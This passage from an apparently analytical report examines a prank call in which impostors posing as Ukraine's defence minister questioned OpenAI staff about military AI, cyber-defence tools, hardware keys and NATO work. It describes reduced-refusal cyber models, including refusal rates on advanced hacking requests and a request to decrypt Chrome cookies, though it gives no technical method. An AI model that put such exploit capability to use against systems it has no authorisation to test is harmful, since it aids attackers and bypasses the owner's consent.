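The pranksters' claim that they had exposed a dispute at OpenAI over military AI for Ukraine goes further than Crampton's remark. None of the three versions in the table links the reluctance to Ukraine specifically. The objection is to a kind of use and would apply to other countries' armies too.

OpenAI had nevertheless already agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes. Perhaps the reluctant colleagues had lost that argument, or perhaps they accepted military work for their own government but were more cautious about a foreign one. Crampton's answer fits either explanation. He may also have exaggerated the reluctance to soften a disappointing answer by blaming absent colleagues.

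Other evidence shows that he did not invent it. In February 2026 Altman wrote a memo to staff about the planned deal for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), Altman wanted the contract to cover any use except those that were unlawful or unsuited to the cloud, and gave domestic surveillance and "autonomous offensive weapons" as examples. Altman's reservation was much narrower than the one Crampton described, because it covered weapons that attack on their own but not a model that helped an officer plan an attack.

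*OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026), which Fortune published five weeks before the recording came out, describes a broader unease. Sarah Yager, who had recently joined OpenAI to lead its human rights work, said that what the military could do with AI "keeps me up at night". She had at first suspected that the job was a publicity stunt, but she reported some early success in influencing the safety of the technology. She was speaking to a magazine and had no need to soften a refusal to a Ukrainian visitor, so her statement is good evidence that such doubts existed at OpenAI. It does not show how many senior people shared them or whether those people could block a project.

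### Why offence and defence are hard to separate

Crampton's point about the line between offence and defence is easiest to follow in network security. Suppose a Ukrainian electricity company connects its substations with a common make of router. Its security team gives an AI model the router's software, and the model finds that a specially formed message lets an outsider in without a password. To confirm this, the team asks the model to write such a message and tries it on a spare router in the office. The message works, the team installs a fix the same evening, and everyone would call this defence.

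But the team now has a message that gives access to every unpatched router of that make. If Russia's railways use the same router, somebody in Kyiv could send them the same message just by changing the address. OpenAI would have received the same requests whether the team meant to protect its substations or to stop Russian trains.

A third case is harder to classify. Hackers are attacking a Ukrainian hospital from a server in Russia that also sits behind one of the faulty routers. Ukrainian specialists use the message to get in and shut the server down. Their government would probably call the operation defensive because the aim is to protect patients, but it involves breaking into somebody else's computer, which OpenAI's usage policies prohibit.

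The example supports Crampton's remark, but OpenAI's existing rule about whose system it is and who gave permission is enough to decide all three cases. Ownership and permission are easier to check than a user's intentions. The rule permits Daybreak Red because Crampton, in Life.ru's Russian version, described it as a way to test "one's own systems" more aggressively.

Permission is a much less useful test on the battlefield, because armies act without the enemy's consent. A model that spots a missile launcher in drone footage can help a city take shelter or help a gun crew destroy the launcher. Destroying it may save just as many people in the city. OpenAI would have to decide whether the purpose, the target or the immediate effect makes a use offensive, and its choice would change which of Ukraine's likely requests count as offensive.

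Public rules give little help with such decisions. Shoker, who often gave feedback on such policies as a researcher at OpenAI, writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that AI companies' descriptions of the military uses they allow are "vague by design". If Shoker is right, a team that explains the difficulty to executives has real influence over what the company allows.

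The difficulty of separating offensive tools from protective ones can also be an argument for caution. Somebody who wants to help Ukraine can say that a supposedly offensive tool is really protective, but a colleague who dislikes military work can reply that a supposedly protective tool will end up being used in an attack. Wilkins's wording puts Crampton's team on the side of helping Ukraine, though the remark about the blurred line would support either position.

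### The defence ministry and the Delta team

Later in the call, Crampton said that OpenAI dealt with Ukraine's defence ministry "primarily through a colleague of ours based in Washington". He added that the colleague had previously worked with the ministry's Delta team.

Ukrainian forces follow the fighting with Delta, a system that puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared map. A drone crew can mark a column of vehicles, and a commander many kilometres away can compare the mark with other reports and decide whether to pull troops back, send another drone or direct artillery at the column. Volunteers began the project, and the defence ministry later took it over. Anyone who worked with its developers would know what Ukrainian units need from software and whom to call.

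Delta also shows why the distinction between offence and defence is awkward for a company like OpenAI. A brigade can use the same map to avoid an ambush or to prepare one, and a language model that summarised the incoming reports would serve both purposes. However, none of the accounts of the recording mentions a plan to connect OpenAI's models to Delta. Crampton brought up Delta to explain who the colleague was, and the colleague's earlier work is not evidence of what OpenAI was supplying.

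The accounts differ slightly on how close that earlier connection was. In Wilkins's English quotation, the colleague had worked "with the Delta team", which could describe a ministry employee, a contractor or a foreign adviser. Life.ru uses a Russian verb that means cooperating with the team. 红星新闻 says the colleague worked in the team, which would mean that OpenAI had hired somebody from the Ukrainian side. Wilkins also writes that OpenAI has "a contact in" the ministry, which could suggest an insider there, but the person Crampton described was on OpenAI's own staff.

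According to Life.ru, Baker told the supposed intelligence chief that OpenAI's partnership with the defence ministry was relatively new and offered to discuss the ministry's needs in more detail. This disclosure was more concrete than anything Crampton said about offensive use. In September, OpenAI had announced only a civilian agreement with the digital ministry.

The partnership may still have been modest, perhaps no more than Daybreak for the ministry's office networks. Baker's offer to hear what the ministry needed suggests that the two sides were at an early stage. The pranksters went further in a statement quoted by Belkin, saying that OpenAI was discussing an expansion of its cooperation with the ministry. In Belkin's own summary of the conversation, the staff describe existing contacts and offer to talk further. That could lead to an expansion, but there is no mention in the summary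 of anyone having agreed to one.

### Contact with the Pentagon

红星新闻 reports that Baker also said OpenAI had been in contact with the Pentagon about helping Ukraine. Wilkins describes "ongoing talks" about supplying Ukraine with AI tools. Neither article quotes Baker directly on this point. Contact could mean a few phone calls to keep officials informed, while "ongoing talks" suggests a negotiation.

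OpenAI had ordinary reasons to speak to the Pentagon, which was already its customer and was Baker's former employer. American companies also generally need a State Department licence before they help a foreign army with weapons, and the State Department consults the Pentagon on these licences. A company considering military work for Ukraine would be wise to ask the Pentagon early. Contacting the Pentagon would also make sense if OpenAI only wanted to avoid duplicating American help with cyber defence.

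Baker's remark is therefore weak evidence of a plan to supply offensive AI, but it does suggest that OpenAI could not decide to do so alone. Even if Crampton's colleagues dropped their objections, the American government could still delay or stop the work. This may be another reason he said OpenAI might not get where it wanted "straight away".

### The Intercept's summary

In its description of the article for search engines and social media, The Intercept wrote that top OpenAI officials said "they want to expand their offensive military AI". This goes further than the officials' quoted remarks. In the article itself, Biddle writes more cautiously that the participants discussed "the possibility of providing offensive capabilities".

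Some evidence supports the stronger version. When the caller asked about offensive AI, Crampton began by saying how much OpenAI wanted to work with Ukraine. He suggested the obstacle might pass with time. In the quotations that Wilkins and 红星新闻 print, he attributes it to colleagues' attitudes and does not mention a rule. The remark about the line between offence and defence sounds like the start of an argument for saying yes, especially if Crampton did call explaining it his team's task. In Life.ru's Russian version, Baker described the cyber defence work as a kind of "pilot project" for a deeper and larger partnership.

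Several details count against it. "Expand" implies that OpenAI already had an offensive programme, but nobody on the call is known to have described one. "Officials" is plural, but Wilkins, Belkin and 红星新闻 all attribute the remarks on offensive use to Crampton alone. Crampton said that he wanted a deeper relationship, which differs from wanting to supply weapons software, and he immediately warned of a general reluctance. Baker spoke of a larger partnership, but the possible next projects that Life.ru lists were better Ukrainian-language models and medical technology.

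Crampton may also have just been polite. He believed he was speaking to the intelligence chief of a friendly country at war, and a flat refusal would have been rude and possibly damaging. Officials who cannot grant a request often praise the relationship, mention difficulties at home and leave the subject open, and his answer did all three. Someone who had spent years in international organisations would know how to answer this way without much thought.

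Crampton said more than courtesy required, though. He could have said that OpenAI would consider the request, or pointed to the civilian purpose of the September agreement. Instead, he told an outsider about disagreements among senior colleagues, and apparently added a reason why their position might be too simple. He was probably more open to military work than many of the people he described, but his remarks are too general to show how far he would have gone.

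It would be fairer to say that one OpenAI official did not rule out offensive AI for Ukraine and said that colleagues were reluctant. Russian state media instead made the claim stronger. On 11 November Belkin wrote for Вести.ru that OpenAI meant to expand "cooperation" with Ukraine in AI. A week later the same site's report on a new interview with the pranksters called it "military cooperation", but cited no further remarks from the OpenAI staff.

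Nothing in these accounts amounts to an offer of AI for attack. Crampton and his colleagues did not name a product for that purpose, propose a contract or give a date. The pranksters would have had good reason to publicise such an offer, but their statement on the day of publication listed cyber defence, more advanced models and talks with the defence ministry.

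## What was said about cyber defence, other joint projects and politics

The OpenAI staff were more specific about cyber defence than about anything else Ukraine might want. They also mentioned a few civilian projects, and Baker answered questions about Donald Trump and Elon Musk. The fullest account of this part of the call is in two short articles that Life.ru published on 11 November, both using material from the pranksters' team.

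### What Ukraine had already used

According to Life.ru, Crampton told the fake Umerov that Ukrainian specialists had used Daybreak Blue to look for weaknesses, check repairs and deal with the consequences of cyberattacks. This list closely matches OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the 10 August announcement that introduced the Blue and Red versions, so Crampton may have been listing the product's functions rather than describing three separate pieces of Ukrainian work. Life.ru does not name an agency, a system or an attack.

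The Ukrainian news site kv.com.ua also reported, on 12 November, that the conversation covered the use of Daybreak Blue to find weaknesses. This is only modest confirmation, because the article gives no source and its account of the three staff and OpenAI's response follows Biddle's so closely that the writer probably worked from The Intercept's report rather than the recording.

The claim is still easy to believe, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was reportedly included in the September agreement, was the main model in Daybreak Blue at its launch. The new part of Crampton's account was that Ukrainians had already started using the tool.

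### Red teams and penetration tests

Life.ru presents Daybreak Red as a possible next stage. It quotes Crampton, in Russian, as calling Red a more advanced variant of the model that allows more "aggressive" testing of one's own systems through red teams and penetration testing.

These are two ways of attacking a system with its owner's permission. Suppose a Ukrainian city's heating company wants a penetration test. It gives the testers a list of systems, perhaps the billing website and the staff email, and two weeks to break in. The testers then report the weaknesses they found, with proof of each.

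A red-team exercise starts from an enemy's goal. The heating company might ask a small team to act like Russian hackers who want to shut down the boilers in January. The team could combine a deceptive email, a weak password and a software flaw, and most of the staff would not know about the exercise. The company would learn whether the hackers could reach the boilers and whether anybody would notice them on the way. The name comes from war games, in which a red team traditionally plays the enemy and a blue team defends. OpenAI's names for the two versions seem to follow this custom.

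Both kinds of test usually require writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a weakness. Daybreak Blue seldom helps write the more advanced ones.

### How far Red differs from Blue

OpenAI normally limits help with hacking by screening users' requests with separate filters and by training the model to refuse some of them. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue removes the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's own refusals in place. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less often and to do better at specialised tasks.

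The company measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several weaknesses into one attack. The table shows the results alongside the access rules that OpenAI gave on its help page in November.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | General models with fewer refusals | Specialised cyber models, plus general models with fewer refusals |
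| Intended work | Code review, analysis of malicious software, response to attacks, checking repairs | Penetration testing, red-team exercises, writing and testing exploits |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations |
| Advanced requests completed in OpenAI's test | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

With its filters on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, so Blue hardly differs from the ordinary product for the most dangerous work. One request was for a Mac program that would bypass the computer's password store and decrypt Chrome's saved cookies. Cookies can keep a user logged in to a website, so a thief who copies them may be able to take over the user's accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain how to do it.

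Crampton's phrase "more advanced" is fair but incomplete. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known weaknesses into working exploits. On a harder exploit test, GPT-5.6 Sol did best within the standard limit on the number of steps. It also did better on a test of finding and reporting weaknesses, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. For a Ukrainian team that already had Blue, the main gain from Red would have been fewer refusals.

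That is still a large gain. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and found two previously unknown weaknesses that an attacker could use together. It reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI also says the model found more than 400 weaknesses in the core of a popular operating system that could give an intruder greater control of a computer. Ukraine could repair its own systems faster with such a tool, and Russia would have good reason to want it too.

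### Whether Red was an offensive offer

Trade publications and OpenAI use the word "offensive" for some of what Daybreak Red does. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes it as a version for advanced defensive tasks "as well as offensive cyber tasks". OpenAI's help page lists a category called "Authorized offensive testing". In the security business this means attacking a system with its owner's consent, so a reader could easily mistake a routine description of Daybreak Red for an offer to help Ukraine attack Russia.

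The published rules do not allow that. Customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Private companies were adopting Red for ordinary commercial work at about the time of the call. TrustedSec, an American security company, announced on 8 October that it planned to use both versions, where OpenAI approved, in penetration tests and red-team exercises for its clients.

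The rules are harder to enforce with Red than with Blue, though. A Ukrainian officer who wanted to break into a Russian network would get little advanced help from GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the officer claimed to have permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber would probably help far more often, so OpenAI has to rely more on checking customers beforehand and monitoring them afterwards. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a newer model and said the company had trained it to stay "within the scope that researchers set". That training should help when the model strays from its task, but it helps less when a user lies about whose system is in scope, so OpenAI still needs to detect such misuse.

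It is also unclear how close Ukraine was to getting Red. According to the pranksters' statement, which Belkin quotes, OpenAI was "preparing" to provide more advanced models. Life.ru, citing the pranksters, also reports plans to give Ukraine access to a more advanced model. But the article says only that Red "may" be the next stage, and the sentence quoted from Crampton describes the product without promising it. Red requires separate approval, and OpenAI warns customers that even a signed contract does not guarantee access, so "may" fits the rules better than the talk of plans. Crampton was probably describing something that Ukraine could apply for.

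### Zier and the hardware keys

According to Life.ru, Zier talked about protecting Ukraine's access with hardware keys and other physical security measures that would make it harder for outsiders to connect. In the Russian-language quotation, she said this would greatly complicate attempts by "the Russians" to compromise the model.

A hardware key is a small device that a user plugs into a computer or holds against a phone. The kind that OpenAI requires for individual Daybreak accounts follows a standard called FIDO2, which works roughly like this:

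1. When the user registers the device, it creates two matching codes. The secret code stays inside the device, and OpenAI stores the public one.
2. At each login, OpenAI's server sends a new random message.
3. The user touches the device and may also have to enter a PIN. The device signs the message with its secret code, in a way that ties the signature to the real website's address.
4. The server checks the signature against the public code and lets the user in.

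The method works well against phishing. If a Ukrainian specialist clicks a link in a fake email and types a password into a copy of OpenAI's website, the hackers still cannot log in with it. The copy has a different address, so the device will not produce a signature that the real site accepts. Intercepting text messages does not help the hackers either, because the login no longer depends on a code sent by phone.

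Several other attacks would still work. Malware on the specialist's computer could wait until after the login and copy the browser's cookies, which is what the Mac program in OpenAI's example was meant to do. A dishonest employee with a valid key could misuse the account, and a thief might steal both the key and its PIN. A key on a Ukrainian account also wouldn't prevent hackers from breaking into OpenAI's own servers to steal or alter a model. Keys would mainly stop outsiders from using Ukraine's access to the model, although "compromise the model" sounds more like stealing or altering it. Zier may have been speaking loosely, or the phrase may have changed in translation.

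Zier also revealed very little, because OpenAI had announced in August that individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September, with existing users given until 1 October to comply. These accounts can't use passwords, text-message codes or the usual recovery by email, and a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account. OpenAI sets separate requirements for organisations, which may be why Zier told a government official that the keys were a possibility.

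Keys confirm that someone holds a registered device. They don't help in a video call arranged through an acquaintance, because a caller can pose as Rustem Umerov without logging in as him.

### Bringing in other Ukrainian bodies

According to the pranksters, OpenAI's representatives were also willing to involve other Ukrainian state bodies responsible for computer networks and critical infrastructure. Life.ru contrasts this with OpenAI's official position that it worked with the digital ministry to protect civilian facilities.

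The contrast is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had offered Daybreak to the Government of Ukraine, and the digital ministry does not run the country's power stations or telephone networks itself. To protect them, OpenAI would have to work with whoever does. Including the energy ministry would be an ordinary way to carry out the September agreement, while including the army's networks would go beyond it. Life.ru does not name any of the bodies, so it is unclear which kind of offer was made.

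New users could not use the digital ministry's login, because OpenAI limits each approval to a named organisation or workspace and forbids customers to extend their access to outsiders. Each additional agency would probably need its own approval, unless OpenAI agreed to a wider arrangement with the government. Either way, OpenAI could ask what the agency did and whose systems it wanted to test.

### The "pilot project" and the civilian ideas

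According to the second Life.ru article, Baker said the cyber work would be a kind of "pilot project" to show what deeper and larger partnership OpenAI and Ukraine could build later. She then reportedly named better performance in Ukrainian and joint work on medical technology as promising areas.

The first idea has a clear practical use, because language models learn from text and far less of it is in Ukrainian than in English or Russian. A clerk who asks a model to summarise a Ukrainian benefits form needs it to use the official terms and not slip into Russian. Better Ukrainian would also help the army, for instance with reports from the front, but Life.ru does not mention that purpose. The medical idea is even vaguer and could mean anything from software for hospital records to the treatment of wounded soldiers.

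Life.ru also reports that the participants discussed closer work with state bodies, including the president's office. It does not report who brought up that office or what it would do with OpenAI's products. The caller could easily have suggested the idea, because Umerov had been a close aide of Zelensky's for years and a prankster playing him would naturally mention the president.

Zier invited the Ukrainians to share their practical experience with OpenAI's tools. The Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders, ministers and military officials, was one possible place to present the results. This would have suited OpenAI because many of the governments it hopes to win as customers send people to Munich, where they would hear from officials who had used the product during a war. Baker had announced the September agreement beside a Ukrainian diplomat at another such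 gathering, the UN General Assembly.

Belkin gives the same list of projects without the Munich idea, and part of the wording is almost identical to Life.ru's. The two Russian outlets probably used the same text from the pranksters' team, so their agreement does little to confirm the list. It is still fairly credible, because pranksters who want to show OpenAI arming Ukraine had no clear reason to invent offers of medical software and better Ukrainian.

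### Baker on Trump and Zelensky

The caller also asked whether the conflict between Trump and Zelensky could affect support for Ukraine. Belkin's article links to a Вести.ru story that cited The New York Times and described relations between the two presidents as close to a complete break.

Belkin and kv.com.ua give different versions of Baker's reply. According to Belkin, she called the situation regrettable and assured the caller that a significant part of the American government, and of OpenAI's staff, "strongly supports" Ukraine. According to kv.com.ua, she expressed regret about Trump's remarks to Zelensky and said that most Americans and most OpenAI researchers supported Ukraine.

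The differences matter because OpenAI was working for Trump's administration. Calling a quarrel regrettable is ordinary diplomacy and blames neither side, while regretting what Trump said comes closer to criticising him. Likewise, saying that most Americans support Ukraine describes public opinion, but saying that much of the government does could imply that officials disagree with their own president. That second claim would be more useful to a Russian state outlet.

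Neither version is clearly more reliable. Belkin works for a state broadcaster and relied on the pranksters. The kv.com.ua article is careless elsewhere. It says the participants discussed supplies of weapons for offensive operations, whereas Biddle writes of offensive capabilities and AI services. In both versions, Baker expressed regret and tried to reassure the caller. Such sympathy would not be surprising, since she had held a senior Pentagon post under President Joe Biden, when the department was sending large amounts of aid to Ukraine. But she was in no position to promise what the government would do, and her estimate of opinion among OpenAI's staff was not a statement of company policy.

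### "In the same boat" over Musk

The conversation also turned to Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, which Ukrainian forces use heavily at the front. Ukraine had complained about limits on its military use. According to Belkin, Baker replied that Musk was, to put it mildly, not fond of OpenAI's chief executive, and that the company therefore considered itself "in one boat" with Ukraine. The Russian phrase, translated literally here, is the usual equivalent of "in the same boat", so Baker probably said that. kv.com.ua confirms only that Musk's name came up.

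What she said about Musk was already public knowledge. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, later left, and now runs a competing AI business. On 29 August, a month or two before the call, the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Маск обвинил руководство OpenAI в присвоении чужих разработок* (2026) that Musk had accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of appropriating other people's work.

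The remark sounds like a friendly joke, and the two complaints have little in common. OpenAI was in a commercial and personal feud with Musk, while Ukraine needed his satellites to keep its units in contact. A real Ukrainian official might have found the comparison worrying. Ukraine's trouble with Starlink came from depending on an American company that could restrict its service, and Daybreak would create a similar dependence on OpenAI, which decides who gets access and can change the conditions for keeping it.

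## OpenAI's investigation and the publication of the recording

OpenAI said it had already been investigating the call for weeks when Vovan and Lexus posted the recording on 11 November. Its first known public comment was a statement to The Intercept from its spokesperson, Nate Evans.

### The order of events

The exact hour at which the pranksters posted the recording is unclear, but the news reports carry times:

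- **11 November, 12:24 and 12:28 Moscow time:** Life.ru published its first article on the call, and a second Life.ru piece followed four minutes later. In New York it was not yet half past four in the morning.
- **11 November, 14:02 Moscow time:** Belkin reported on the call for Вести.ru and mentioned that the recording was on Telegram.
- **11 November, 18:53 New York time:** Biddle published his article, with OpenAI's confirmation. It was almost three in the morning of 12 November in Moscow.
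- **12 and 13 November:** The Ukrainian site kv.com.ua covered the story, followed by Wilkins at Futurism.
- **18 November, from 08:21 Moscow time:** Russian outlets carried the pranksters' interview with RIA Novosti. One of the earliest reports was RT's *Вован и Лексус разыграли руководство OpenAI* (2026), from Russia's state-funded international broadcaster.

OpenAI had reasons to stay quiet until 11 November. An announcement would have publicised an embarrassing mistake, and the authorities may have asked the company to wait. But its silence let the pranksters give the first account of the call, and Belkin's report includes no comment from OpenAI. Other companies dealing with someone claiming to be Umerov also got no public warning, although OpenAI may have warned some of them privately.

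### What Evans said

Evans opened the three-sentence statement that Biddle quotes by saying that "weeks ago" OpenAI had begun "a thorough investigation into the call's authenticity". That covers whether the caller was really Umerov, but not whether the three staff revealed anything they shouldn't have or followed the company's rules for meeting foreign officials. OpenAI may have looked into those matters too, but Evans did not say so.

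An investigation that began before publication also means somebody had already become suspicious. Evans did not say who raised the alarm or how soon after the call. One of the three might have written to the real Umerov's office afterward and received a puzzled reply, or the intermediary might have mentioned the meeting to a colleague in Kyiv.

He then said that OpenAI had acted "internally and with the relevant authorities". These could be the FBI, the State Department, a European police force or the Ukrainian government. "Acted with" is also vague and could describe a joint inquiry or one phone call in which an official confirmed that Umerov knew nothing about the meeting. An FBI inquiry would suggest that the American government saw a possible intelligence threat, while a call to a Ukrainian office would have been a simple identity check. kv.com.ua reported an internal investigation "with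 the participation" of the authorities, which is more definite than what Evans said.

OpenAI concluded that the call was a prank by "individuals with a history of targeting officials and other companies". Evans named neither the pranksters nor Russia. The two men also call what they do pranks, but Matulionis, the Lithuanian adviser who fell for the same false Umerov, spoke of Russian special services. The milder word suits OpenAI, because a prank is over once the recording is published, whereas an intelligence operation would raise the question of what else the callers wanted. The evidence may also not have supported a stronger word.

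Evans did not say when OpenAI identified the callers. "Weeks ago" refers only to the start of the investigation, so the company may have done so in October or only when they posted the video under their own names.

Evans said that the company "took action to prevent similar situations from happening in the future", but he did not say what had changed. One effective measure would be to call an official's office before any meeting, using a number that did not come from the caller or an intermediary. That would probably have exposed the false Umerov even though, according to the pranksters, a real Ukrainian official had arranged the call. Requiring callers to turn on their cameras would help less, since Stolyarov has fooled people on video before.

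### Whether the investigation had finished

A week after Evans spoke of a completed inquiry, the pranksters told RIA Novosti that OpenAI had officially confirmed the prank and "are conducting an investigation", according to RT's version of their comments. Вести.ru reported that they added that the company should start with its own leaders, who were responsible for national security and still fell for such tricks.

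The pair were most likely retelling Evans's statement loosely. They did not claim any other source inside OpenAI, and their joke about the leadership works better if the investigation is still open. OpenAI could have started a second inquiry into its staff's conduct, but there is no evidence that it did. Evans's account is the better one to follow on the investigation he described.

### Ukraine's response

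The Ukrainian embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Biddle, and kv.com.ua quoted no Ukrainian official the next day. Kyiv had little to gain from commenting. A detailed reply would have meant admitting that a Ukrainian official had brought the pranksters to OpenAI, if the story about the intermediary is true, and even a truthful denial would have given the recording more publicity.

Вести.ru ended its report on the interview by mentioning that Ukraine's military intelligence agency had added Vovan and Lexus to its database. It gave no date, and the listing may be unrelated to OpenAI.

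The call does not seem to have ended Ukraine's cooperation with OpenAI. On 17 November, Zorz (2026) reported in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that Ukraine's digital ministry was using Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure.

### How the press presented the call

On the first day, Russian outlets mostly treated the call as a source of information about OpenAI's plans. Life.ru's second headline said that the pranksters had "learned" of plans to expand cooperation with Ukraine, and Belkin promised readers details of the help that OpenAI was preparing. Life.ru's first headline was more careful and called the plans "alleged". (The site illustrated both articles with pictures that its editors had made using ChatGPT.)

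By 18 November, coverage focused mainly on the deception. The pranksters called it a "paradox" that a company which teaches AI to tell truth from lies was vulnerable to impersonation, one of the oldest human skills. ПРАЙМ and Вести.ru printed the remark near the top of their articles. Both also called the planned cooperation with Ukraine "military", probably following RIA Novosti, but RT's shorter report did not.

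American coverage focused more on OpenAI's embarrassment and military ambitions. According to Biddle's headline, the pranksters "fooled" the company, and his first sentence describes a candid conversation about "arming Ukraine". That phrase suggests weapons, but the only help the staff described in any detail was cyber defence. Wilkins was harsher, calling the 17 minutes "humiliating" and the affair a "gaffe with alarming implications".

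The text of the kv.com.ua article calls the callers pranksters, but the page title, which search engines usually display, calls them Russian "agents" who discussed weapons for Ukraine. The site was therefore harsher on the callers than Biddle was, and it repeated the most dramatic reading of the conversation. This article alone is not enough evidence to judge the Ukrainian press.

The pranksters told RIA Novosti that they hoped OpenAI would now be less zealous. The American articles probably helped them more with this than the Russian ones, because OpenAI's employees and executives are far more likely to read The Intercept or Futurism than Вести.ru. Those who already disliked military work could now quote a colleague's remarks about offensive use. That doesn't make the American coverage wrong, since the public had good reason to want to know what OpenAI's national security staff say to foreign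 governments in private.

### The claim about "military secrets"

According to the headline of Wilkins's article, OpenAI's leaders discussed "military secrets" with the pranksters. The table shows which of the main disclosures were public before 11 November.

| Subject | Already public | Apparently new |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak in Ukraine | OpenAI had offered the government access | Ukrainian specialists had already used Daybreak Blue |
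| Daybreak Red | It was for red-team exercises and penetration tests | It might be Ukraine's next step |
| Hardware keys | Individual Daybreak users needed them | They might protect Ukraine's access |
| Ukraine's defence ministry | "Defense organizations" in general used Daybreak | OpenAI had a fairly new partnership with the ministry, mainly through a colleague in Washington |
| The Pentagon | It was a customer of OpenAI | OpenAI had been in contact with it about helping Ukraine |
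| Offensive use | Altman had set limits, and the head of human rights work was uneasy | Crampton spoke of a general reluctance |
| Civilian projects | OpenAI supported journalism and education in Ukraine | Better Ukrainian-language models and medical technology were possible next projects |

Much of the public information was easy to find. In August, for example, well before the recording came out, the trade magazine Pipeline published OpenAI's description of Daybreak Red as a tool for "red teaming and penetration testing". The right-hand column is less certain, because people who follow Ukraine's defence ministry closely may already have known about its partnership with OpenAI.

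"Military secrets" is an exaggeration, at least for what the pranksters chose to publish. None of the new items is a military secret in the usual sense, such as a unit's position, a weapon's design or an operational plan, and Wilkins does not point to one. The article's main examples are Crampton's remarks on offensive use, the contact at the defence ministry and talks with the Pentagon. These are confidential business matters, some of them politically awkward.

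Crampton's description of the colleague in Washington who had worked with the Delta team is one detail that could still help Russian intelligence. Few people can fit it, so a hostile service could probably identify the colleague and then try to break into their email or approach them under a false name.

### Whether a spy could have done the same

Wilkins asks what would stop "malicious actors" from getting the same kind of meeting, and notes that OpenAI supplies AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Researchers whom AFP interviewed for the South China Morning Post article say Vovan and Lexus have become a tool of information warfare. If they are right, OpenAI officials had already met with such actors.

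A spy could also do more harm than a prankster, because a prankster has to end the deception to publish it. A spy posing as Umerov could have thanked the three and suggested another call. Once the staff thought they knew him, he could have taken up Baker's offer to discuss the defence ministry's needs, asked for the names of the engineers involved and later sent them a document containing malware. He might also have recommended a fake Ukrainian agency for Daybreak.

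But a meeting does not give anyone access to a model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes the safeguards for security firms that use the company's cyber models on behalf of clients. Depending on the work, they can include identity checks, agreed limits on what to test, logging, monitoring and human oversight. The firm does not pass its access to the model on to the client. A fake agency that came through such a firm would also face questions from the firm, and one that applied directly would need OpenAI's approval.

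The classified work is even more removed from a video call with a foreign visitor, because it runs on the Pentagon's own networks with security-cleared staff. Two of the three people on the call had held senior Pentagon posts and would have known not to discuss it. Outsiders can learn little from the call about how well OpenAI protects those systems.

These limits are weaker against a patient impostor. Identity checks work best when the people doing them are independent of the people who want the deal. If Baker's team had introduced a Ukrainian agency as a trusted partner, the staff who approve accounts might have asked fewer questions. OpenAI's investigation is mildly reassuring, since somebody there grew suspicious before the pranksters went public. But outsiders don't know how long that took or whether it was luck, so they cannot tell if OpenAI would have caught a spy before the second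 meeting.

Wilkins's argument is therefore strongest for conversations and personal contacts, and weaker for the models and the classified systems.

### OpenAI's work with NATO

On 17 November, six days after the recording came out, OpenAI announced a larger piece of defence work in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The company said it was giving NATO's core institutions access to "advanced cybersecurity models" to help protect the alliance's networks. The arrangement runs through the NATO Communications and Information Agency. The headline of Tucker (2026), *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, is slightly stronger than OpenAI's own wording, which is only "advanced".

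OpenAI said that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, often parts of words. At that rate, a model could read a program of a million tokens 300,000 times in a month. But the figure is a maximum, and it counts "raw" input and output, so it probably includes the same code many times as AI agents reread it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify the period the figure covers.

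Dylan Browne, who runs the NATO agency, said in a statement quoted by Zorz that studying the agency's token use would help it control costs and "evaluate competing solutions". This suggests that NATO has not committed itself to OpenAI, despite its heavy use.

The results that Zorz reports come from other European bodies:

- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four weaknesses in software that EU institutions rely on. Fixes are available for all four.
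- ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' own networks, examined 27 software projects with several companies' models. The people who maintain the software assessed 88 possible problems and confirmed 95% of them, but OpenAI cannot take all the credit for that.
- CERT Polska, Poland's response team for cyber incidents, found six weaknesses in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment with help from OpenAI's models. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. After MikroTik released fixes, the team confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already seen.

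The Polish case is ordinary cyber defence, with a weakness, a test and a repair. NATO's Crossed Swords exercise, which Tucker says took place in November with OpenAI's help, is harder to classify. Teams used Daybreak to create and test AI agents for "cyber operations", with an emphasis on human control. Armed forces use "cyber operations" to mean both attack and defence, and an exercise can teach skills for both without harming a real opponent. The distinction that Crampton had called hard to draw therefore soon came up again in OpenAI's work with NATO.

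The NATO work was not a response to the prank. Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* had described the company's interest in the alliance in March. According to the article, European governments were likely to follow more slowly, because depending on an American supplier conflicts with their wish to control their own technology. By November, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and national agencies in Germany and Poland had access to OpenAI's cyber tools. This access is much narrower than running a government on ChatGPT, but it suggests that worries about sovereignty had not kept OpenAI out of sensitive work.

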